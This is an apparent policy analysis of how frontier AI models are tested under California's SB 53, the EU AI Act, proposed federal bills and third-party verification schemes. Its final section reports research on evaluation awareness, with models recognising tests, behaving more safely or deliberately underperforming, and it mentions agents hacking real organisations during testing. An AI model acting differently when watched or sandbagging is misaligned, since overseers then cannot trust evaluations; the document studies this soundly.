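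The Code's safety and security chapter sets out the details, in a procedure that is recognisably plan-do-check-act. The developer identifies the risks and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm. It then analyses each risk using model evaluations and other evidence, such as incident databases, research literature and forecasts. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

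The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. This is useful because an official can check the forecast a year later to see whether the company understood its own progress. The company must state in the framework whether input from governments and other outsiders affects decisions to go ahead with a model, and it must confirm the framework at least two weeks before release. The lighter tests it runs during development do not have to meet the Code's quality standard for evaluations.

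Even a programme-based rule tends to accumulate detail. The Code commits companies to allocating responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's report on how to interpret that commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), includes a detailed checklist.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but companies may show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

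### Who chooses the tests

The table compares the three regimes. The EU column combines the Act with the Code, whose details apply to companies that rely on it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards** | Three routes to catastrophe, set by law | The same three | A set list, plus any others the developer finds |
| **Test methods** | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, but they must be "state of the art" |
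| **Danger thresholds** | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Developer chooses and must justify them |
| **Timing** | Developer chooses, but must summarise results by release | The same | Full assessment before release; developer chooses when to run lighter tests |
| **Outside testers** | Developer describes its approach and reports their role | The same | Required, with exceptions |
| **Official access** | Summaries and incident reports | The same, plus whatever the new office adds | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself |
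| **In force in December 2026?** | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts January 2027 | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

All three leave the developer to write the test and choose the score that counts as dangerous. They differ more in what an official can find out afterwards. The definition of a controlled programme requires that an overseer can inspect the work. The EU regime meets that definition, but SB 53 gives no official a routine right to examine the tests behind a summary.

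The EU began to use its powers in late August 2026, when the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* give slightly different dates. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The EU has not published findings from these inquiries, so it is too early to say whether the powers have improved testing.

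Coglianese and Crum's main European example of a "leash" is the risk-management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk uses of AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Congress could displace SB 53, because the law provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that discourages state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), but an executive order does not repeal a state law.

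### Trust but verify

SB 53's supporters also defend it as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. The report argues that SB 53 addresses this dilemma by obliging companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

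Singer and colleagues trace this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose guiding principle was "trust but verify". A working group wrote the report after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill, in 2024.

Coglianese and Crum, by contrast, favour programmes because they think uniform rules will never suit such a varied technology. Singer and colleagues' argument would still hold if good uniform tests turned out to be possible, since officials could use the evidence from company programmes to write those tests.

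Officials need comparable results, though, to learn much from several companies. The California legislature seems to have recognised this, because it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in SB 53's findings. The Act standardises the reports' headings but lets each company choose its tests. Suppose one developer reports that novices with its model did no better than novices with a search engine, and another reports that its model scored 62% on a question set. Officials would learn something about each model but very little about which was more dangerous.

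SB 53 also does little to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act does bar developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the Act, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. These provisions are much more likely to expose a company that lies than one that runs weak tests and describes them honestly.

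Singer and colleagues say that even with the Act in place, California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, left out the outside audits he had included in SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast reports that he told an audience in February 2026 that the audits could return under the next governor. Illinois's frontier AI law already includes an audit requirement. For the UK, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development.

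A regulator of any kind would have to compete for staff. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer, however, joined a government agency, California's Office of Emergency Services.

### Regulating the company

A law must also define whom it covers. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both base this on the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is a mistake and would apply the law to large AI developers as companies.

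Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, which used the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations of training compute. No research had shown that models above that line were especially dangerous. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the figure as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better partly because it spent longer reasoning after a user asked a question, and training compute doesn't measure that. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

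Even counting the training compute is difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used when one model generates training data for another, and what to do about runs that fail and restart. If a model covered by the law designs a more efficient successor, the successor might need too little compute to be covered. Regulators could settle all these points, but different states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the limit.

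Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold based on a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing, and they want many of the requirements to address what the company does as a whole. For instance, a developer might need to protect its algorithmic secrets or watch for insiders who could sabotage its safety systems. No test of a finished model would cover either. They also expect any dangerous properties to emerge during training, before there is a finished model to test.

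Fixed tests are difficult to apply to AI products because what is being tested can change. These products now combine several models with other software and varying amounts of reasoning time. A regulator that writes a test has to specify which combination the developer should use, but customers may use a more powerful one a month later. A developer with a general duty to manage its risks would have to test the new combination as well.

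But choosing whom to regulate doesn't determine what to require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their proposal is compatible with requirements of varying strictness, and they don't endorse any in particular. A legislature could select companies by spending and then give them all the same government safety test.

SB 53 already combines the two approaches, since its main duties depend on both training compute and company revenue. A laboratory that spent billions of dollars on training but sold very little would escape those duties, though a spending threshold would cover it. Neither a revenue threshold nor a spending threshold would cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

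### Whether companies need an order

Some critics think companies will test without a mandate. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public for the time being, because its own tests had shown that the model could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. It gave access instead to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could improve their defences, though no law required the tests or the restricted release. Lyons argues that developers know their own models best and have commercial and reputational reasons to be careful, that lawsuits over actual harm would strengthen those reasons, and that industry standards would develop from experience.

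Lyons was attacking a reported White House plan for government approval of new models, a much heavier requirement than a duty to run a programme, so some of his objections don't apply here. He warns that compliance costs would shut out start-ups, but SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. He also doubts that officials could certify a model as safe when its developers can't predict all its failures, but officials wouldn't have to certify anything under a programme duty. The argument that companies already police themselves does still apply because, if correct, it would make any testing requirement unnecessary.

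Mythos is weak evidence for that argument. It shows that one company acted carefully once, in a case where release could have damaged software that its own customers used. The public knows about the case because Anthropic announced it. If another developer had found the same abilities and released its model quietly, there would be no announcement to count as evidence against the argument.

In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A mandate also makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework when a competitor gets ahead. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and justify it.

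Lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt. To decide whether a developer was careless, a court needs evidence of what the developer tested and what it found, but a developer with no duty to keep such records may not have them.

John Bailey, also at AEI, takes a different view from Lyons. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, partly because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

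If the large developers already test as thoroughly as Lyons believes, a duty to write down and follow their methods should be a fairly small burden. It could still do some harm if companies respond by promising less than they used to. Nobody has yet shown whether the frameworks published since January 2026 are weaker or stronger than the voluntary ones. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle the matter either, because neither OpenAI's own testing nor SB 53, which had been in force for more than six months, prevented it.

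## The case for outside testers

Under SB 53, the company that chooses the tests also runs them and writes the summary that officials read. A third group of reformers sees this as the law's main weakness, which would remain even if the legislature had written the tests. They want somebody outside the company to do the testing, or at least to check it. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, gives the usual reasons, which are that outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and that they bring more kinds of expertise. But CDT also points out that assessors still find it very hard to build evaluations that measure what they want to measure, and changing who runs the tests doesn't solve that problem.

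These reformers disagree about who the outsider should be. Some want government examiners, and others want private bodies that government licenses.

### Calls for government testing

On 2 June 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called a new White House order on voluntary model testing a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he said that before releasing models with dangerous capabilities, developers must share them with the government and operators of critical infrastructure. By August, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked real organisations, he wanted "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Sharing a model would let officials choose and run their own tests, but it would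 not by itself let them stop a release.

Some senators wanted that power too. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes a September draft that would have put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Around the same time, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to pass a separate bill for mandatory review, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is enough to stop a bill that a senator tries to pass without a recorded vote, so the defeat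 shows little about how many senators support mandatory review.

The most detailed plan for government testing comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for having no systematic check on compliance. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would still write its own safety framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for it in five areas:

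- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

One team of federal examiners would then test the models against the federal standards and the thresholds in the developer's framework. Another would examine the company's safety practices, much as standing Federal Reserve teams do at the largest banks. ARI wants both because they catch different failures. Testing can show that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while an examination can show that the developer never ran the test.

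The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the public's margin of safety. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development, internal use or release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Normally, a developer whose framework met the standards could release a model without asking permission. But if officials and a company disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, ARI thinks further development or release should stop until they settle the dispute. In those cases the plan comes close to approval regulation, the system used for new medicines.

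### What approval regulation assumes

Under approval regulation, a firm may not release a product until a government body has accepted its test results. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) system for drugs would work for frontier AI. The FDA sets requirements for drug trials, the firm runs them, and the FDA uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell the drug.

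In their account, the required tests and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the firm would gather on its own, so the firm tests more. A drug company also expects to bring its next product to the same officials, so it has good reason to stay honest with them. Most of the cost comes from the trials, not the final decision.

The system depends first on the regulator being able to say what the product is. A drug is a molecule, and patients take the same molecule the firm tested, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model is much less stable, because its developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to new software, and either change can make it more dangerous. A regulator that required fresh approval for every change would soon have an enormous queue. If it required approval only once, customers might use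 something nobody had tested.

Approval also depends on measuring the risk. Drug regulators know many of the ways a medicine can cause harm, such as liver damage, and have established methods of measuring them. They can also use large samples. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). That limit is useful to a patient who will take one course of treatment.

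The same arithmetic is much less comforting for an AI model. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000, and at that rate somebody who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that the attacker is no more skilful than the testers. The deeper problem, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is that testers look for the disasters they have already imagined. Regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

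The regulator must also be able to see the firm's work. A company can hardly hide a clinical trial, since it has to register the drug and work with hospitals, doctors and statisticians, but an AI developer can train and test a model in private. Secrecy may be the easiest of the problems to solve, because there are few frontier developers and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice and report it. Since Carpenter and Ezell wrote their paper, the EU's AI Office has gained the power to demand documents and evaluate models itself.

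Deciding when to require approval is harder. A failed drug does no harm on a shelf, but an unreleased model can do damage if someone steals it or it gets out of its test environment. In 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing their hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Approval at release would have come too late to prevent those attacks. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run, but officials would then have to decide before the new model existed, relying on tests of the previous model and forecasts about the new one.

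Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the tests it wants. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments and submitted another 8 for review.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval of AI models. American drug regulation began in 1906 with a power to remove products from the market. Approval before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators might also start with lighter rules and learn gradually from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is a poor plan if people cannot recover from the first serious failure.

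### Approval without a rulebook

The White House order that Gottheimer criticised creates a voluntary programme for testing models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, leads the programme, which evaluates offensive hacking capabilities, according to a commentary by Charlie Bullock first published by Lawfare. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 30-day review of models that developers choose to submit. Bullock notes that officials had considered a mandatory FDA-style system.

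Here the government does the testing, so the developer cannot pick an easy test. But the examiners measure only one kind of ability. They do not check whether the developer followed its framework or whether the framework was any good, and a programme that tests for hacking ability does not protect against a model helping with biological weapons.

ARI complains that the administration is now "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the United States has a form of approval regulation that Congress never passed. ARI gives no list of blocked releases, and it is arguing for a statute that would replace the present arrangement, so the claim needs better evidence. It is plausible, however, because a developer that expects to bring every new model to the same officials has a strong reason to agree when they ask for a delay, just as a drug company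 does.

An unwritten veto would be worse than a written one. A developer could not prepare for the test, and a company appealing a decision would have no published standard to cite. Outsiders could not tell whether officials had held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Officials could also drop the practice overnight without having to explain why.

### Does government have the staff?

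Many people doubt that government could test frontier models well, even with clear legal powers. The agency enforcing New York City's hiring law, for example, had authority over bias audits but, by its own commissioner's account, no expertise in AI. Inspectorates can also grow large. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022.

Frontier AI would need far fewer. If there are ten frontier developers, the top of Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate for the United States, ARI's five areas of risk would produce 50 examinations in each cycle. Suppose each one kept six people busy full time. The government would need 300 examiners, or 1,500 if the work turned out to be five times as heavy. (The team size is a guess, but it would have to be wildly wrong to bring the total anywhere near 60,000.)

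Finding the right 300 people is the harder part. They would need to be nearly as good at elicitation as the developers' own staff, who earn far more than most officials. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. ARI thinks government can keep enough deep expertise but may not keep up with the amount of work as the number of developers, products and areas of risk grows. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, which suggests that a government can hire capable testers when it makes the effort.

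Hadfield and Clark (2026) raise a different objection in *Regulatory Markets*, that government could recruit excellent engineers and still fail, because public bodies are bad at taking the financial risks that new technology requires. They expect AI regulation to need its own inventions, such as software that automatically searches for ways round a model's safeguards. Private investors will pay for those inventions only if somebody is required to buy them.

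This is a good argument for paying private firms to develop tests, but not for letting them decide whether a developer passes. A government examiner could buy the software. Private verifiers would also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else, and Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still need technical experts to supervise the verifiers.

### A market in private regulators

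Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that present AI regulation has two gaps. Governments can't turn general aims into technical requirements fast enough, so they leave the detail to industry. But industry then makes choices that voters should control. One international standard for managing AI, for example, tells a company to pursue objectives such as fairness and lets the company decide what those objectives are. Their proposed remedy works as follows:

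1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A company can choose between them and switch.
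4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can penalise it. It may also build tools that test or control the company's systems directly.
5. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience. They are not supposed to compete on leniency, because a lenient regulator should lose its licence.

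Hadfield and Clark apply the design to biological weapons. The government would announce a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would decide which companies to license, using a general principle such as whether a company's work "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and replace the principle with more exact measures as they learned more.

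The design could also help companies that operate in several countries. Each government could license the private regulators it trusted, so governments would not have to agree on one test. A developer could then choose a regulator licensed in most of the countries where it wanted to sell.

But the design works best when government can count the results. Officials can compare private car regulators by how often the cars they oversee crash. They can't compare red-teaming companies by the number of biological attacks that followed, so the expert group would have to judge the quality of the testing itself. That takes much the same expertise as testing the models, which was assumed to be scarce.

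The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. With only five to ten frontier developers, adding a layer of private regulators would save the government little supervision. Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three AI companies could not sustain a competitive market for private regulators. If there were only three verifiers, officials might hesitate to revoke one's licence because the other two might not be able to take on its clients.

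### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would put part of this idea into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House in July 2026. In an announcement from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork".

The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

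| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report by release; report serious incidents |
| **Large frontier developer** | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
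| **Very large frontier developer** | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its risk controls are good enough |

The middle tier partly closes SB 53's gap for developers that spend heavily but sell little, although a laboratory with no sales would still escape the federal framework and audit duties. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models within the law.

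A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license the verifiers. Applicants would submit a plan setting out their benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

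A large developer could choose any competent third party with no financial stake in the company to carry out its annual audit. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially followed its own framework. Very large developers would also choose a licensed verifier, which would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records and would report at least every six months.

The verifier would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the response was enough. The verifier could not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Under Secretary could also order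 an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings.

The duty to hire a verifier would begin no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. That is sensible if the market develops slowly, but the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. ARI says no healthy market in verifiers exists today, and its own plan works without one. The FRONTIER Act has no such fallback for routine adequacy assessments, although the annual audits would still go ahead.

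In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, perhaps as part of a larger package.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has already passed a law requiring AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows California's SB 53 but adds the audit requirement, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first comes under the rule if that is later.

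The developer hires the auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework, and examines the developer's internal controls for compliance. The auditor's report must explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

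This is a compliance audit, so an auditor could pass a company whose framework sets its danger thresholds too high. It would still improve on SB 53, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the tests took place.

Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of the bill, which passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5.

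As with SB 53, the revenue threshold resolves most of the start-ups' objection. Their worry that each state will add its own variation is more serious. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal legislation would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in December 2026, its audit requirement would start in December 2027, a few weeks before the Illinois one.

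California has started with the supply of testers. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on two questions the laws left open: whether the most powerful developers should have to accept evaluators inside the company, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Until California answers the second question, a verifier can meet the state's standards even though nobody has settled what its audits must show.

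Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that requiring an assessment by law can weaken it, because companies tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Verifiers also depend on the companies they check for fees and access.

### Who decides what is good enough

The plans differ most clearly in who makes each choice.

| | Who picks the test | Who picks the tester | What the outsider checks |
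|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2026 order** | Government | Government does the testing | Hacking ability only |
| **FDA-style approval** | Regulator sets requirements | Firm runs the tests; regulator reviews them | Whether the product is safe enough to release |
| **ARI** | Developer, above a federal minimum; examiners add their own | Government at first, perhaps with private verifiers later | Compliance and adequacy |
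| **Hadfield and Clark** | Private regulator, to meet a government outcome | Developer, from a licensed list | Whether the outcome is met |
| **FRONTIER Act audit** | Developer | Developer | Compliance |
| **FRONTIER Act assessment** | Developer writes its tests; verifier picks methods for judging them, with government approval | Developer, from a licensed list | Mainly adequacy |
| **Illinois** | Developer | Developer | Compliance |
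| **California** | Not yet settled | State sets standards and keeps a registry | Not yet settled |

ARI would let private verifiers share the compliance work once enough of them exist. At first, a verifier of the developer's choice would work alongside government examiners in each area of risk. Later, two verifiers could do most of the work, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. The FRONTIER Act has private verifiers judge adequacy, but ARI would never allow this, because that judgement shapes the next set of federal standards and is therefore a matter of public policy.

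The disagreement matters because the bill defines risk controls as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits and estimates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At a 6% chance, the expected loss would be $60 billion and the model would fail. No existing evaluation can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 6% chance, so the result would depend on the verifier's own judgement.

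Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make the value judgements and private regulators to work out the methods. By that standard, the FRONTIER Act delegates too much, because it lets a private firm decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept in return for a useful model. The Under Secretary could narrow the firm's discretion by writing stricter minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill allows.

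## Can the right tests be written in advance?

A regulator that writes a test into law has to decide what will count as evidence of safety before anyone has seen the model. Supporters of fixed tests think officials can do this well enough for the test to be useful. Coglianese and Crum doubt it because AI products vary so much. Even when a test covers only one hazard in one kind of model, a pass can prove less than it seems to, or the test can stop working before anyone can change the law.

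### What a clean result proves

Suppose a rule requires a developer to send a model 2,000 dangerous requests, and the model refuses every one. The limit on its true failure rate comes from the same calculation as in a drug trial. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

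**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 2,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.15%. If users sent ten million similar requests, the model could fail 15,000 times without contradicting the test result. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

Software can send three million prompts, so a rule could require them. Making the prompts independent is harder. If the 2,000 requests are 100 basic requests, each reworded 20 times, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a given request, the developer has run only 100 trials and the limit is 3%.

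The limit also holds only if the test resembles real use. China's fixed question banks set how many questions a company must ask, but an attacker will look for a request that isn't in the bank.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks this problem has no solution. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool and every setting, including tools that did not exist when they certified the model. He would keep testing before release as a baseline and rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in the real world. (Stoica chairs Arena, a company that ranks AI models, so he may have a commercial interest in continuous assessment.)

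This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but it hardly justifies having no minimum test. Developers' own tests have the same limit, since developers can't try out tools that don't exist yet either. Watching for harm after release offers little protection if the first serious failure could be a biological attack.

### How quickly a test goes stale

SWE-bench Verified was one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. Models had to repair 500 real faults from public software projects, and hidden checks tested their repairs. OpenAI released the test in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. The company used it to help track capabilities under its own safety framework, but stopped using it eighteen months after its release.

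OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden checks required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked. That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although the group had earlier put the error rate at only 5–10%.

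The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a remembered detail from the software's release notes that the hidden checks required. Every frontier model in the company's investigation could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks.

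OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Over eight months, the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

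If a regulator had followed OpenAI's advice in February and written SWE-Bench Pro into a rule, it would have had to rewrite the rule by the summer. But these tests are unusually exposed, since anyone can download the code they come from. A regulator could pay experts to write private questions and replace them regularly, as some governments do with school examinations. OpenAI also found that AI agents now make faulty tasks easier to spot, which should reduce the cost of maintaining a government test. The episode is therefore strong evidence against naming a public benchmark in law, but much weaker evidence against requiring developers to take the regulator's current test.

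### Models that recognise a test

Even when test questions are secret, a model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which inflates its score, or deliberately underperform, which makes it look less capable than it is.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from ordinary use. Each model judged 746 transcripts, some of each kind. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from ordinary use, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading American developers did better than its predecessors.

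Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model working on a task may never consider the question unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

*SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, measured how often models suspected a test without being prompted. In hazardous tasks where researchers could read the model's reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single-step episodes and 6% of longer ones where they acted and saw the results. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. At those rates, if it recognised every official test but suspected nothing in ordinary use, the official result would understate its rate of unsafe actions by more than a third.

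That comparison can't show that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the episodes may have differed in other ways. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, and describes a case where a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test, considered refusing, and made a dangerous pour anyway.

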